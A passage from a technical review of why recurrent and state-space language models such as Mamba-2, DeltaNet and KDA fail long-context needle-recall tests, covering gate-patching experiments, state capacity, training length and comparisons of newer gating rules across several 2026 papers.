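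Poor probe accuracy shows only that the model had not singled out the right profession, which could still have been in the state. A probe doesn't receive the person's name, so if the state held every profession under its owner's name, the probe would have no basis for selecting the right one. The model does have the name and might still retrieve the profession.

### Changing the gates at ten tokens

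Stronger evidence comes from experiments that changed the gates directly, a technique called patching:

1. The researchers ran the marked and unmarked versions of each prompt and recorded Δ at the ten digits of the target number, in every layer and head.
2. They ran the unmarked prompt again, but replaced those gate values with the ones from the marked prompt.
3. They did the reverse, running the marked prompt with gate values from the unmarked one.

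With the borrowed gates, accuracy on unmarked prompts rose almost to the level on marked prompts. In the reverse test, accuracy on marked prompts fell to the unmarked level. The mark therefore seems to work almost entirely by changing the gates at those ten digits. The model can produce the borrowed gate values itself, so this result is more informative than one from an arbitrary change.

Yarden and colleagues also multiplied the gates at the ten digits by arbitrary constants. Large factors raised accuracy on unmarked prompts to nearly 100%, and factors below one lowered it to nearly zero. So the state can carry a phone number to the end of the list if the model writes it strongly enough.

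This doesn't show why the usual strength was too low. Writing a needle more strongly would also help if interference were the main problem. By the earlier noise calculation, a needle written three times as strongly stands out as well as an ordinary one would in a state nine times as large. The researchers also had to know where the right number was, which the model had failed to detect.

### Relevance reaches the gates late

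Why are the gates wrong when the model has already read the name it should look for? Yarden and colleagues trained probes to tell the last digit of the target number from the last digits of other numbers, using the token's vector at each layer. With the mark, the probes could tell them apart within one or two layers, but without it they needed nearly ten to reach their best accuracy.

The difference emerged even more slowly in the gates. Probes that saw only the gate values improved gradually over roughly ten layers, starting near the layer where the difference first became readable in the vectors. This delay appeared with and without the mark, but without the mark the whole process started at a later layer.

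We should expect some delay, because the model has to carry the name from the question to the entry, compare the two names, pass the result to the digits and turn it into larger gates. Each step can use only what earlier layers have produced. With the mark, the model doesn't have to compare the entry's name with a distant one.

The 8-billion-parameter model has 56 layers, so a delay of ten or even twenty would do no harm if the model stored phone numbers in its later layers. To check whether it does, the researchers patched the gates in the first layer, then in the first two, and so on. Accuracy rose as the patch extended through a stretch of early and middle layers. In the earlier part of that stretch, the vectors already distinguished the target, but the gates did not yet do so well enough. Patching the whole vector, which also changes the keys and queries, had a similar effect, so the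 gates seem to be the main problem in these layers.

Boesch and Wee also found that their very small models needed more than one layer to store information selectively. In one task, the distractors reused the keys of the real pairs with new values, so a gate couldn't reject them by their vocabulary. One-layer models always failed, while some two-layer models succeeded. They suggest that the first layer detects keys that already have a value and the second uses that information to control its writes, but they did not isolate that mechanism.

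Their results also suggest that an early question doesn't make the task easy. Models that read the text in both directions read the question before the haystack on the backward pass, but they solved the task in only three of ten training runs. Left-to-right models solved it in one of ten, and a difference this small could easily be chance.

### Late gates may be a training problem

Yarden and colleagues do not settle why information about relevance appears so late. Ordinary training may favor nearby context, or the cause may be the design, which computes each gate from a single token's vector. If training is the cause, late gating is one way the fourth explanation works rather than a separate explanation.

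Boesch and Wee trace the problem in their own models to training. They argue that when the loss covers only one answer at the end of the text, the part of the model that controls writing gets almost no signal about what to store. In 512-token texts, all six runs failed when the distance between the pairs and the question increased on a fixed schedule. With the same architecture and number of training steps, all six runs that increased the distance only while the model was answering well succeeded.

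This fits Lindqvist and Orvieto's finding that direct training on recall teaches what ordinary training does not. Codestral Mamba also consistently outperformed the other model on phonebooks, and Yarden and colleagues presume that instruction tuning is the reason. The two models have the same state size per layer, but they also differ in depth and training data. Waleffe and colleagues expected fine-tuning on phonebooks to help but didn't try it.

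### A few heads do most of the retrieval

Gates affect recall most in the heads that do the retrieving, and there seem to be few of these. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, found a similar two-step mechanism in Transformers and in Mamba models. Suppose a prompt lists words with numbers, one pair per line, and then asks for the number that goes with "scallops":

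1. A gather head collects each pair into the line break that follows it, so that one token summarizes the whole line.
2. In a later layer, an aggregate head compares these summaries with the question and takes the number from the line that matches.

With 20 pairs, the Transformer Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly 85.6% of the time. Disabling one gather head lowered this to 76%, and disabling one aggregate head lowered it to 62%.

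The same heads matter for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which a model must match the right answer to its letter. Disabling 30 retrieval heads cut Llama-3.1-8B's score from 68.1% to 38.7%. Doing the same to Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model distilled from Llama-3.1-8B, cut its score only from 60.7% to 58.1%. Bick and colleagues conclude that the recurrent model spreads the task over many weaker heads. Its aggregate heads also put weight on tokens next to the line breaks, which adds noise to the answer.

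Poorly set gates could produce this blur. The weight that a recurrent head gives to an earlier token depends on how strongly the head wrote that token, how much the token has faded since, and how well the token's key matches the query. The head sets the write strength when it reads the token. If it writes a line break and the neighboring tokens equally strongly, only the match between key and query can separate them later. But overlapping keys would also blur the pattern, and Bick and colleagues did not measure the gates.

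They attribute the weakness to the fixed-size state, but this is hard to reconcile with MMLU, where each question has only four answer choices. One of their experiments suggests that training matters more. They trained each Mamba-2 layer separately to imitate the matching layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and the assembled model scored 33% on MMLU. Restoring one original attention layer raised the score to 50%. But Llamba-8B, which has the same architecture as the assembled model, reached 60.7% with fuller training and no attention layers.

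Even so, attention heads are an effective remedy. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) kept ten of a Transformer's 512 attention heads and got 99% accuracy on lists of this kind, compared with 13% when they kept none.

Some recurrent models may not retrieve in these two steps. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) found that in associative recall, Transformers link keys to values as they process the input. Mamba and most other recurrent models seemed to make the link only at the last state, in a single layer. Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the use of shallow models and synthetic tasks. Either way, the layer by which the gates need to detect a needle may vary between models.

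### Reading the text twice

If a model is given the document and question twice, it can use the question to choose what to store on the second reading. In *Just read twice*, Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024) repeated both in this way before letting models answer. This raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across 16 recurrent models and six tasks.

But transformers improved too. The table compares models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the same data. The Based model combines linear attention with a short window of softmax attention.

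| Model | Training tokens | Read once | Read twice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10 billion | 42.5 | 51.1 | 8.6 |
| Based | 10 billion | 31.8 | 44.2 | 12.4 |
| Mamba | 10 billion | 25.1 | 38.2 | 13.1 |
| Transformer | 50 billion | 47.8 | 57.8 | 10.0 |
| Based | 50 billion | 40.3 | 51.8 | 11.5 |
| Mamba | 50 billion | 34.7 | 46.5 | 11.8 |

A Transformer keeps every key and value, so better selection of what to store can't explain its gain. The recurrent models gained only about 4 points more than the Transformer after 10 billion training tokens, and less than 2 points more after 50 billion. Most of the benefit probably comes from something that helps both kinds of model, such as processing the document a second time with the question already in context.

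Arora and colleagues also built a recurrent model, JRT-RNN, that processes the first 1,024 tokens in both directions. Its representation of a word in the document can therefore depend on a question that comes later, although its state is no larger than Based's. With 360 million parameters, JRT-RNN averaged 42.9 on the recall tasks, compared with 29.2 for Based and 43.4 for a Transformer. Reading in both directions doesn't account for the whole gain, because JRT-RNN also had an extra training objective and read some of the shorter documents twice.

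The advantage shrank on documents of 2,000 tokens, which extend past the part JRT-RNN reads in both directions. On the document-extraction task FDA, JRT-RNN scored 28.4, Based scored 19.1 and the Transformer scored 65.2 when each was trained on 10 billion tokens.

### What happens when the question comes last

Recall can fail even when the question comes first and the model needs to keep only one small fact. When the question comes last, the model has to keep everything it might be asked about, so query-first failures don't rule out that the state is too small in that case.

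Arora and colleagues make this difference precise with a task in which a model reads two sets of items and has to find the items they share. The model has to remember the first set while it reads the second, so the memory it needs depends on the size of the first. A needle test is an extreme case, with one item in the question and thousands of tokens in the text. Arora and colleagues trained Based models on the task, and those that read from left to right did better when the smaller set came first. The gap tended to be larger in models with smaller states, so state size can matter in one order and hardly at all in the other.

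Capacity may also play a part when the question comes first. If the gates fail to keep out the wrong entries, the state still has to hold most of the phonebook. Late gating would then let in wrong entries that interfere with the right one. This would fit the decline that remained with longer phonebooks even when the right entry was marked. Varying the size of the state in a query-first test would help separate the effects of late gating and interference, but both of Yarden and colleagues' models have a state of 1,048,576 numbers per layer.

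Other evidence suggests that a state of this size has room for a 200-entry phonebook, which has at most about 3,400 tokens. The noise calculation for random keys implies that one such layer could hold about 50,000 associations before recall fell to half. But the keys of phone numbers overlap far more than random keys, because every entry uses the same ten digits in the same format.

Late recognition probably matters less in RULER's single-needle tasks than in a phonebook, because the needle sentence repeats words from the opening instruction, which mark it much as the word "target" marks an entry. It also cannot explain the near-zero scores on haystacks made entirely of needles, where no gate at any depth could pick out the right needle.

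Yarden and colleagues' results may also be specific to Mamba-2, where a head that writes a wrong entry strongly also fades the right one. Models that control writing and fading separately could write the same wrong entry and lose less of the right one.

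## Telling a full state from an unfamiliar length

If the state is full, recall should fall as the text adds information, even in few tokens, whereas if the model has only run past its training length, recall should fall as the text adds tokens, even if they contain little information. Essay haystacks can't separate these causes, because a longer essay has both more tokens and more information. Results from other tests suggest that both causes are real. With repeated filler, DeltaNet's collapse seems to depend on the text's length relative to the training length, but with essays or lists of facts, recall often falls well within the training length.

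### DeltaNet's two results

On S-NIAH-1, the DeltaNet model that Yang and colleagues trained from scratch scored 98.8% at 8,000 tokens, while the one that Haller and colleagues distilled scored zero at 2,000. The update rule alone can't explain this difference, but the two models differ in several ways besides distillation.

| | From scratch | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.3 billion | About 1.7 billion |
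| Training | Next-token prediction | Imitating SmolLM2 |
| Data | 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu | 10 billion tokens of FineWeb |
| Training length | 4,000 tokens | Probably 512 tokens |
| S-NIAH-1 at the training length | 99.0 | 98.8 |
| S-NIAH-1 at twice the training length | 98.8 | 96.2 |
| S-NIAH-1 at four times the training length | Not tested | 0.0 |

The scores are nearly the same when length is measured in multiples of the training length. Yang and colleagues tested only up to 8,000 tokens, so their model might also fail at 16,000.

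The other differences explain less. Haller and colleagues don't report state sizes, and their student may well have a smaller state. But it scored 96.2% at 1,000 tokens, and the next 1,000 tokens only repeat the same five sentences, so the delta rule adds little to the state. The Gated DeltaNet student was distilled the same way and scored 81.8% at 2,000 tokens, so distillation doesn't always cause a zero. The smaller amount of training data could have contributed.

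One result doesn't fit the length explanation well. Fine-tuning on SmolTalk probably used longer sequences. Afterward, DeltaNet scored higher with essays but still scored zero on 2,000 tokens of filler. SmolTalk conversations average only about 900 tokens, so the model may still have seen few long texts. But its remaining failure seems to involve the filler's repetition as well as its length.

With essays, the two models' results no longer match when length is measured in multiples of the training length. The from-scratch model returned 18.6% of numbers at its training length of 4,000 tokens, while the distilled model returned 99.2% at 512 tokens and 77.0% at twice that length. The from-scratch model's recall of UUIDs also fell, from 85.2% at 1,000 tokens to 22.4% at 4,000. Neither length exceeds its training length, so an unfamiliar length can't be the reason for its low recall.

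### Needles with more information

*Kernelized Linear Attention* gives stronger evidence against the length explanation. It compares 340-million-parameter language models on needles that contain increasing amounts of information. The models were trained on 15 billion tokens in sequences of 2,048, and the test contexts are no longer than that. At 1,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet recalls nearly all needles that are words but almost none that are UUIDs.

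The paper's own layer, KATA, is linear attention with a larger key. It multiplies each number in the key by itself and by every other number, which expands a key of 64 numbers to 2,080 without adding learned parameters. The dot product of two expanded keys is the square of the original dot product. For identical unit-length keys it is still 1, but a dot product of 0.1 between different keys falls to 0.01, which weakens the interference.

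KATA-M1 expands the whole key. KATA-M2 splits it into two halves of 32 numbers and expands each half separately, which gives 1,056 numbers and a state about half the size of KATA-M1's. DeltaKATA-M1 adds the delta rule to KATA-M1. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Word, 1K | Number, 1K | Number, 2K | UUID, 1K | UUID, 2K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.6 | 93.0 |
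| Gated DeltaNet | 99.6 | 38.4 | 74.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| KATA-M1 | 99.4 | 98.6 | 91.0 | 75.8 | 45.8 |
| DeltaKATA-M1 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 90.8 | 58.4 |
| KATA-M2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 91.0 | 61.6 |

KATA-M2 has half the state of KATA-M1, but in the paper's small two-layer models its state is still 16.5 times as large as that of a Gated DeltaNet with the same head width (135,168 numbers against 8,192). The larger state goes with much better recall of UUIDs, as the capacity view predicts. But KATA-M2 also beats KATA-M1 on UUIDs despite having a smaller state, which the paper attributes to the smaller factors being easier to learn. Changing how KATA-M2 normalized its queries and keys also raised its UUID score at 2,000 tokens from 22.4% to 61.6%, with the same state size.

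Gated DeltaNet's decline is also weaker evidence of a full state than it appears. The paper calls the S-NIAH-1 needle a word, but in the standard version of RULER the answer is a number and the haystack is repeated filler. If the paper used that version, the drop from 99.6% to 38.4% came from changing the haystack, and only the change from a number to a UUID added information to the needle.

Even that step partly reflects the longer answer. If a number has seven one-digit tokens and errors are independent, a score of 38.4% means the model gets about 87% of tokens right. At that rate it would complete about 1% of 32-token UUIDs, close to the measured 0.4%. At 2,000 tokens the same calculation gives 27%, so something besides answer length also makes the UUIDs harder there.

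The rise from 38.4% to 74.8% when the text doubles is the oddest result. With 500 prompts at each length, chance can't explain it, and a model with a full state should not recall more after reading more. At the shorter length, the model most likely failed to retrieve a number that its state still held. Lindqvist and Orvieto saw a similar dip in a KDA model, and an exact prefix removed it. If the same is true here, the 38.4% is a poor measure of how much the state had kept.

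Yang and colleagues' larger Gated DeltaNet, with 1.3 billion parameters, doesn't show this pattern. It returned 100% of numbers and 86.6% of UUIDs at 1,000 tokens. It also had more training data, and its state may have been larger. The small model's failure on UUIDs could therefore come from poor training as easily as from a full state, but not from an unfamiliar length. Recall training alone largely fixed a similar failure in Lindqvist and Orvieto's KDA model.

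### More facts at the same length

A more direct test keeps the length fixed and changes the number of facts. In *Overflow Prevention Enhances Long-Context Recurrent LLMs*, Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) gave Falcon-Mamba-Inst-7B between 15 and 160 random key-value pairs, always padded to 1,200 tokens, which is well within the 8,000-token maximum it was trained on. The model answered slightly more than 80% of questions correctly when there were few facts, but recalled only a handful of facts when there were many. The length never changed, so it can't explain the decline.

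Ben-Kish and colleagues call this memory overflow. They also split the text into chunks, had the model read each one separately, and used the most confident answer. Accuracy then hardly depended on the number of facts, which supports the idea that too many facts in one state cause the errors.

But the state should have had room. Each layer holds 65,536 numbers, enough for about 3,000 associations by the noise calculation for random keys, and the whole text had only 1,200 tokens. The model had not been trained on lists of random pairs, and it may have spread their keys out poorly. In a separate experiment, Ben-Kish and colleagues trained two-layer Mamba models on the task itself, with texts of 384 tokens. Models with larger states recalled more facts, but most recalled fewer than the 128 they were trained to retrieve.

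### Longer texts at the same state size

*Kernelized Linear Attention* also contains evidence for the length explanation. On MQAR, the small models were trained on at most 64 pairs in 256 tokens and tested on up to 1,024 pairs in 4,096 tokens. KATA-M2 recalled 97.0% of the values at 4,096 tokens. With rotary position encoding, which rotates keys and queries by an angle that depends on their position, the same model recalled 97.9% at 512 tokens but only 0.3% at 4,096. The state size and the facts were the same with and without rotary encoding, so unfamiliar positions alone can ruin recall.

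The KATA language models use this position encoding, and their test scores collapse beyond 2,048 tokens, as do the softmax model's. Gated DeltaNet scores highest at those lengths.

Gated DeltaNet's MQAR scores suggest that as its state grows, the limit on its recall can change from the state's capacity to the unfamiliar length of the input. The table compares its scores at two state sizes with the noise calculation for random keys, using 8,192 candidate values and the state of the whole model.

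| Pairs | Tokens | State 8,192: predicted | State 8,192: measured | State 32,768: predicted | State 32,768: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,024 | 92 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| 512 | 2,048 | 40 | 52 | 100 | 67 |
| 768 | 3,072 | 16 | 28 | 99 | 35 |
| 1,024 | 4,096 | 8 | 17 | 92 | 19 |

The smaller model does slightly better than the calculation predicts, so a full state could explain its decline. The larger model has four times the storage but recalls barely more than the smaller one at 4,096 tokens, where the calculation predicts 92%, so something other than storage must limit it. However, the calculation is only a rough guide for a gated model, and the number of pairs was as unfamiliar as the length.

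### What each explanation predicts

The five explanations predict different results when researchers change one factor at a time. In the table, "longer test text" means more repeated filler, which adds tokens but almost no information.

| Explanation | Larger state | Longer training sequences | Longer test text | More information at the same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state is full | Holds proportionally more facts | No change for a given set of facts | Little change under the delta rule | Recall falls, and large needles go first |
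| The update rule loses the fact | Less overwriting, but the same fading | Little change unless the gates change | Recall falls with distance after the needle | More writes overwrite more, but the needle's own size matters little |
| The length is unfamiliar | No gain, and perhaps an earlier collapse | The collapse moves to longer texts | Recall collapses past the training length | No effect within the training length |
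| Training doesn't teach recall | Little gain | Gain only if the text rewards distant recall | Recall falls at distances that training rarely rewarded | Recall falls, but recall training restores it |
| The gates decide too early | Helps if unwanted entries interfere | Little change | Little change if the gates reject the filler | Extra entries hurt less if a mark identifies the needle |

Under the capacity view, Zhou's bound also implies that the number of facts a state can hold is inversely proportional to the number of bits in each fact. A state that can hold at most 550 seven-digit numbers should therefore hold at most about 100 UUIDs, since both sets contain roughly 12,800 bits. If recall failed because of fading or an unfamiliar length, there would be no reason to expect the limits to match in this way.

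### An experiment that would separate them

Such an experiment would need to vary the factors independently in language models with the same architecture and data:

1. Train models with three state sizes at three training lengths, for example 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. Expanding the keys as KATA does would enlarge the state without adding parameters.
2. Train a second set with extra rewards for recall, such as repeated sentences and more weight on tokens that need distant context.
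3. Give a copy of every model a short round of state passing, which makes long-text states familiar without changing the state's size.
4. Test at half, one, two, four and eight times the training length. At each length, vary the number of distinct facts and fill the remaining space with repeated text.
5. Use both numbers and UUIDs, prompt with the exact prefix, and count correct tokens as well as complete answers. A softmax model with the same training would show how much harder the longer answers are.

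If state passing removes a collapse, the unfamiliar length was the main cause. If recall training removes it within the training length, the state had room that the model had not learned to use. A collapse that survives both treatments would be good evidence of a full state if it occurs at the same number of facts for every training length and that number grows in proportion to the state size.

With three runs per setting, steps 1 and 2 require 54 training runs. *Kernelized Linear Attention* reports that training its Gated DeltaNet took about 29 hours on one H100 GPU, so the total would be around 1,600 GPU-hours, or more with the larger states.

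The tests should also read the memory separately from the rest of the network. *Kathleen Remembers* did this with models of under a million parameters. At four times the training length, the full model recalled 0.5% of needle bytes, but reading the memory alone still recovered 90%. The rest of the network's outputs drowned out the correct answer. Training on texts of varied length fixed this and raised the full model's recall at that length to about 81%.

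In the closest study so far, *When Less Memory Helps*, Park and Yang (2026) trained small models on lists of random key-value records. A cue before each list named one key, and a question at the end asked for the value of either that key or another one. The cue reduces what the model has to keep without shortening the list, so an unfamiliar length should lower accuracy on both kinds of question, while a full state should mainly lower accuracy on questions about the other keys.

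Most of the experiments used RWKV-7, a recurrent model whose update rule is similar to Gated DeltaNet's. One model with a state of 16,384 numbers was trained on lists of up to 1,024 records. At that length it recalled 95% of the cued records and 7.5% of the others. Training on longer lists extended cued recall to longer lists, but uncued recall followed the same declining curve for every training length. Models with smaller states began to need the cue at shorter list lengths. In lists of 128 records, the cue raised recall by 77 percentage points at a width of 128, by 28 points at 256, and hardly at all at 512.

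This is good evidence that both limits exist and that a single model can reach either one, depending on the question. Park and Yang attribute the uncued curve to memory capacity, but 7.5% of 1,024 records is only about 77, while Lindqvist and Orvieto's ratio of one association per 32 numbers would allow about 500. So the curve may reflect how well this architecture learns to use its state rather than how much the state could hold.

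Most of these results also come from a single training run per model, and longer lists always contained more records as well as more tokens. Padding the lists with filler would separate the effect of more records from the effect of more tokens, and adding state passing would test whether the limit on cued recall comes from unfamiliar states.

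## Which gating mechanisms retain more

Several papers from 2026 try to improve recall by changing how a model edits its state. Each reports needle scores for its own design and for a shared set of older ones, often with almost the same training recipe, so their rankings can be compared. Across these papers, models that combine gates with the delta rule score higher on average than models of the Mamba family, which only have gates. But the order among the combined models changes from paper to paper, and most of the newer designs lead by no more than the amount an older design's relative score can change between studies.

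### Separating erasing from writing

In KDA, the write strength βₜ does two jobs. It sets how much old content the update removes and how much of the new value it writes. *Gated DeltaNet-2*, which NVIDIA researchers released in May 2026, gives each job its own channel-wise gate:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Diag(αₜ)(I − (bₜ⊙kₜ)kₜᵀ) + (wₜ⊙vₜ)kₜᵀ

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The erase gate bₜ has one number for each key dimension, and the write gate wₜ has one for each value dimension. Unlike KDA, the head can add a new value without erasing anything (bₜ all zeros, wₜ all ones) or clear the content under the current key without writing anything (bₜ all ones, wₜ all zeros).

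With keys of length one, KDA's erase step can only shrink what the state holds, but the extra freedom in the new step lets it enlarge the state too. For example, with a key of (0.6, 0.8) and an erase gate of (1, 0), a row of the state that holds (1, −1) becomes (0.64, −1.48). This may be why some Gated DeltaNet-2 states grew until training failed in the KDA+ experiments.

The NVIDIA researchers trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, in sequences of 4,000 tokens. They also trained versions with only one channel-wise gate. Another version kept both gates but dropped the delta rule, so it writes additively and applies bₜ to the query instead.

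| Version | S-NIAH-2, 4K | S-NIAH-3, 2K | MK-NIAH-1, 4K |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDA | 89.0 | 63.2 | 28.0 |
| Only the write gate is channel-wise | 90.6 | 71.4 | 30.6 |
| Only the erase gate is channel-wise | 92.1 | 84.6 | 35.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 93.0 | 89.8 | 37.8 |
| Both gates, no delta rule | 85.4 | 72.1 | 30.9 |

The last two rows are the cleanest test of the delta rule, since the two models have the same state size, parameter count and training. Removing the rule lowered scores by 7 to 18 points. But the version without it still beat KDA, which has the delta rule, on UUIDs and on similar needles. Either the two new gates help about as much as the delta rule on these tasks, or results vary enough between training runs that comparing single runs is unreliable.

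### Correcting keys as well as values

The delta rule corrects the value stored under a key. Two papers from October 2026 add a correction on the key side. *Gated Slot Attention-2* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) builds on GSA, which routes facts through a set of slots. Each head keeps two matrices, and the layer computes a slot vector for every token as its address in both. One matrix stores the token's key at that address and the other stores its value, both with erase and write gates like those of Gated DeltaNet-2. To read, the layer multiplies the first matrix by the query to get a blend of the slot vectors whose keys match, then uses that blend to look up the value in the second matrix.

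Li and colleagues used the same model size, token count and training length as the NVIDIA team. Averaged over the three single-needle tasks at 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, the original GSA scored 44.0% and GSA2 scored 72.8%. More than half of the gain came from a change in how the model reads its memory. GSA applies a softmax to the slots before it looks up the values, and GSA2 uses a function that lets several slots contribute at once. GSA2 scored 55.6% with the softmax restored. The key-side correction added little on these tasks. A version with Gated DeltaNet-2's value-side rule in both matrices scored 72.0%, and one with the key-side rule in both scored 60.2%.

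GSA2 has 128 slots by default, and its average fell to 62.6% with 64 slots and to 61.7% with 256. A lack of memory can't explain the drop at 256, because more slots mean a larger state. The larger version may have been harder to train, or scores may vary by ten points between similar runs.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual DeltaNet*, keep KDA's single matrix and add a second correction after each update. If S′ is the state after the KDA step, the new state is

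Sₜ = S′ + γₜv̂ₜ(τₜkₜ − S′ᵀeₜ)ᵀ

The vector v̂ₜ is the new value scaled to length one, eₜ is a gated version of v̂ₜ that picks out some of its channels, and τₜ is the dot product of vₜ and eₜ. Reading the state with eₜ returns a blend of the keys already stored with similar values. The update moves this blend toward the current key with strength γₜ, so that similar content takes up fewer places.

This could cause trouble when two facts share a value. Suppose Paris and Oslo have orthogonal keys and the same code. If βₜ and γₜ are both one and eₜ selects every channel, storing the code for Oslo erases it for Paris. Dual DeltaNet did especially well on UUIDs even though they reuse the same 16 characters, so the trained gates apparently avoid the problem.

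Qian and colleagues trained models of three sizes on sequences of 2,048 tokens, and models of the same size had equally large states. They also tested Mamba-3, which has a head-wise gate and no delta rule. Mamba-3 rotates its keys by angles computed from the text, and each write mixes the current token's key-value product with the previous token's. The single-write version (SISO) adds one such product per token, and the multi-write version (MIMO) adds four. The table gives the average score over S-NIAH-1, 2 and 3 and MK-NIAH-1 at 1,000 to 4,000 tokens.

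| Parameters | Training tokens | Mamba-3 SISO | Mamba-3 MIMO | Gated DeltaNet-2 | KDA | Dual DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 5 billion | 13.0 | 11.7 | 26.9 | 38.1 | 40.6 |
| 340 million | 15 billion | 35.0 | 41.5 | 48.6 | 51.2 | 53.9 |
| 1 billion | 50 billion | 47.3 | 60.7 | 69.4 | 64.3 | 74.5 |

KDA scores well above Gated DeltaNet-2 in the smallest models but below it in the largest. Gated DeltaNet-2 has more gates to learn, so it may need more training before they help. A ranking from small models therefore doesn't reliably predict the ranking in larger ones.

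Dual DeltaNet has the highest average score at every model size, but its results on individual tasks vary widely. At 340 million parameters and 2,000 tokens of text, it recalled 37.2% of UUIDs, compared with 13.6% for KDA, but only 67.2% of numbers in essays, compared with 95.6% for KDA. In the largest models, it matched or beat KDA on every task and at every text length.

### Keeping a second state

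*Integral DeltaNet*, from November 2026, leaves the update rule alone and adds a second matrix, Xₜ, which holds a running average of the ordinary state:

Xₜ = SₜDiag(λₜ) + Xₜ₋₁Diag(1 − λₜ)

A gate computed from the current token sets how much to read from each matrix, separately for each key dimension. At the start of training, λₜ is about 1/1,024 in every channel. At that rate, a fact held in the ordinary state for 200 tokens and then overwritten remains in the average at about 18% of its strength, which halves over about the next 700 tokens.

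The paper uses a small example to show what a second state can do. Three two-dimensional keys satisfy k₁ = k₂ + k₃, and the correct answers are "no" for k₁ and "yes" for k₂ and k₃. Reading from a single matrix S is linear, so Sk₁ always equals Sk₂ + Sk₃. If the reads for k₂ and k₃ both favor "yes", the read for k₁ does too, regardless of the gates. A model that mixes two states in proportions that depend on the query can answer all three correctly.

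The researchers built integral versions of KDA and Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN-2) with 1.3 billion parameters and trained them on 100 billion tokens. Integral KDA recalled 99.6% of numbers hidden in 4,000 tokens of essays, compared with 70.0% for KDA. Integral GDN-2 scored 67.2% on MK-NIAH-1 at 2,000 tokens, compared with 32.8% for GDN-2, but did worse on the 4,000-token essay test, with 65.2% against 74.2%. Both integral models store twice as many values in their state as the originals, so some of the gain may come from the extra storage alone. A KDA model with a doubled state would be a fairer comparison.

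Peng, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, in *Gated KalmaNet*, also store a second matrix, for a different purpose. The delta rule takes one step toward fitting the newest key-value pair. Gated KalmaNet instead looks for the matrix that best fits all pairs so far, with less weight on older ones:

minimize λ‖S‖² + Σ ηᵢ‖Skᵢ − vᵢ‖²

To do this, it needs the usual sum of ηᵢvᵢkᵢᵀ and also a sum of ηᵢkᵢkᵢᵀ, which records how the keys overlap so that a read can correct for it. If λ is negligible and the keys are linearly independent, a head can return every value exactly. Linear independence is a much weaker condition than orthogonality. But a head with 128 key dimensions can have at most 128 linearly independent keys, so storing more facts than that brings errors back.

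When trained directly on MQAR, Gated KalmaNet recalled more than Mamba-2, DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and GLA at every length and width Peng and colleagues tried. They also trained language models with 2.8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens at a length of 4,000 tokens, then on another 25 billion at a length of 128,000. On RULER's synthetic recall tasks, which include needle tests, Gated KalmaNet kept up with the other recurrent models at 4,000 tokens but fell behind on longer texts. On long-document questions, it did better than those models by a relative margin of at least 10%.

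Peng and colleagues think that pretraining on natural text does little to teach the model what to keep in such artificial prompts. That is plausible, and it would explain why a model trained on MQAR does fine there. The fading weights are another possible cause, since they favor recent pairs.

### The same rules in four studies

Six update rules appear in at least three of the four papers with detailed needle tables. Each cell below gives the scores at 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. The first three score columns come from 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens from the same web dataset, with a training length of 4,000 tokens and the same peak learning rate and batch size. The last column comes from Qian and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models, for which 4,000 tokens is twice the training length.

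| Rule | Task | *Gated DeltaNet-2* | Li and colleagues | *Integral DeltaNet* | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | S-NIAH-1 | 100.0 / 97.0 | 62.4 / 41.6 | 99.8 / 69.0 | – |
| Mamba-2 | S-NIAH-2 | 99.6 / 62.6 | 73.6 / 23.0 | 98.6 / 65.8 | – |
| Mamba-2 | S-NIAH-3 | 38.6 / 14.4 | 0.0 / 10.6 | 46.6 / 13.2 | – |
| Mamba-2 | MK-NIAH-1 | 21.2 / 21.4 | 18.6 / 14.0 | 21.2 / 18.4 | – |
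| Mamba-3 SISO | S-NIAH-1 | 99.0 / 63.4 | 98.0 / 82.0 | – | 75.4 / 16.6 |
| Mamba-3 SISO | S-NIAH-2 | 99.0 / 59.4 | 96.6 / 37.8 | – | 50.2 / 24.8 |
| Mamba-3 SISO | S-NIAH-3 | 35.6 / 12.2 | 43.8 / 14.0 | – | 28.8 / 11.0 |
| Mamba-3 SISO | MK-NIAH-1 | 27.4 / 20.2 | 37.0 / 25.6 | – | 35.0 / 12.2 |
| Mamba-3 MIMO | S-NIAH-1 | 99.8 / 93.0 | 99.8 / 98.4 | – | 83.0 / 43.2 |
| Mamba-3 MIMO | S-NIAH-2 | 98.8 / 64.2 | 98.6 / 55.0 | – | 97.4 / 56.4 |
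| Mamba-3 MIMO | S-NIAH-3 | 72.4 / 29.2 | 24.8 / 11.8 | – | 50.8 / 7.0 |
| Mamba-3 MIMO | MK-NIAH-1 | 19.2 / 18.0 | 55.8 / 25.8 | – | 35.4 / 19.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet | S-NIAH-1 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 94.6 | 99.2 / 91.6 | – |
| Gated DeltaNet | S-NIAH-2 | 100.0 / 87.2 | 97.2 / 60.2 | 99.6 / 89.8 | – |
| Gated DeltaNet | S-NIAH-3 | 54.2 / 60.6 | 69.0 / 37.2 | 63.2 / 20.0 | – |
| Gated DeltaNet | MK-NIAH-1 | 37.0 / 27.8 | 37.8 / 28.2 | 39.0 / 25.0 | – |
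| KDA | S-NIAH-1 | 100.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 99.6 | 97.6 / 96.4 |
| KDA | S-NIAH-2 | 100.0 / 89.0 | 95.6 / 50.2 | 79.8 / 70.0 | 100.0 / 54.2 |
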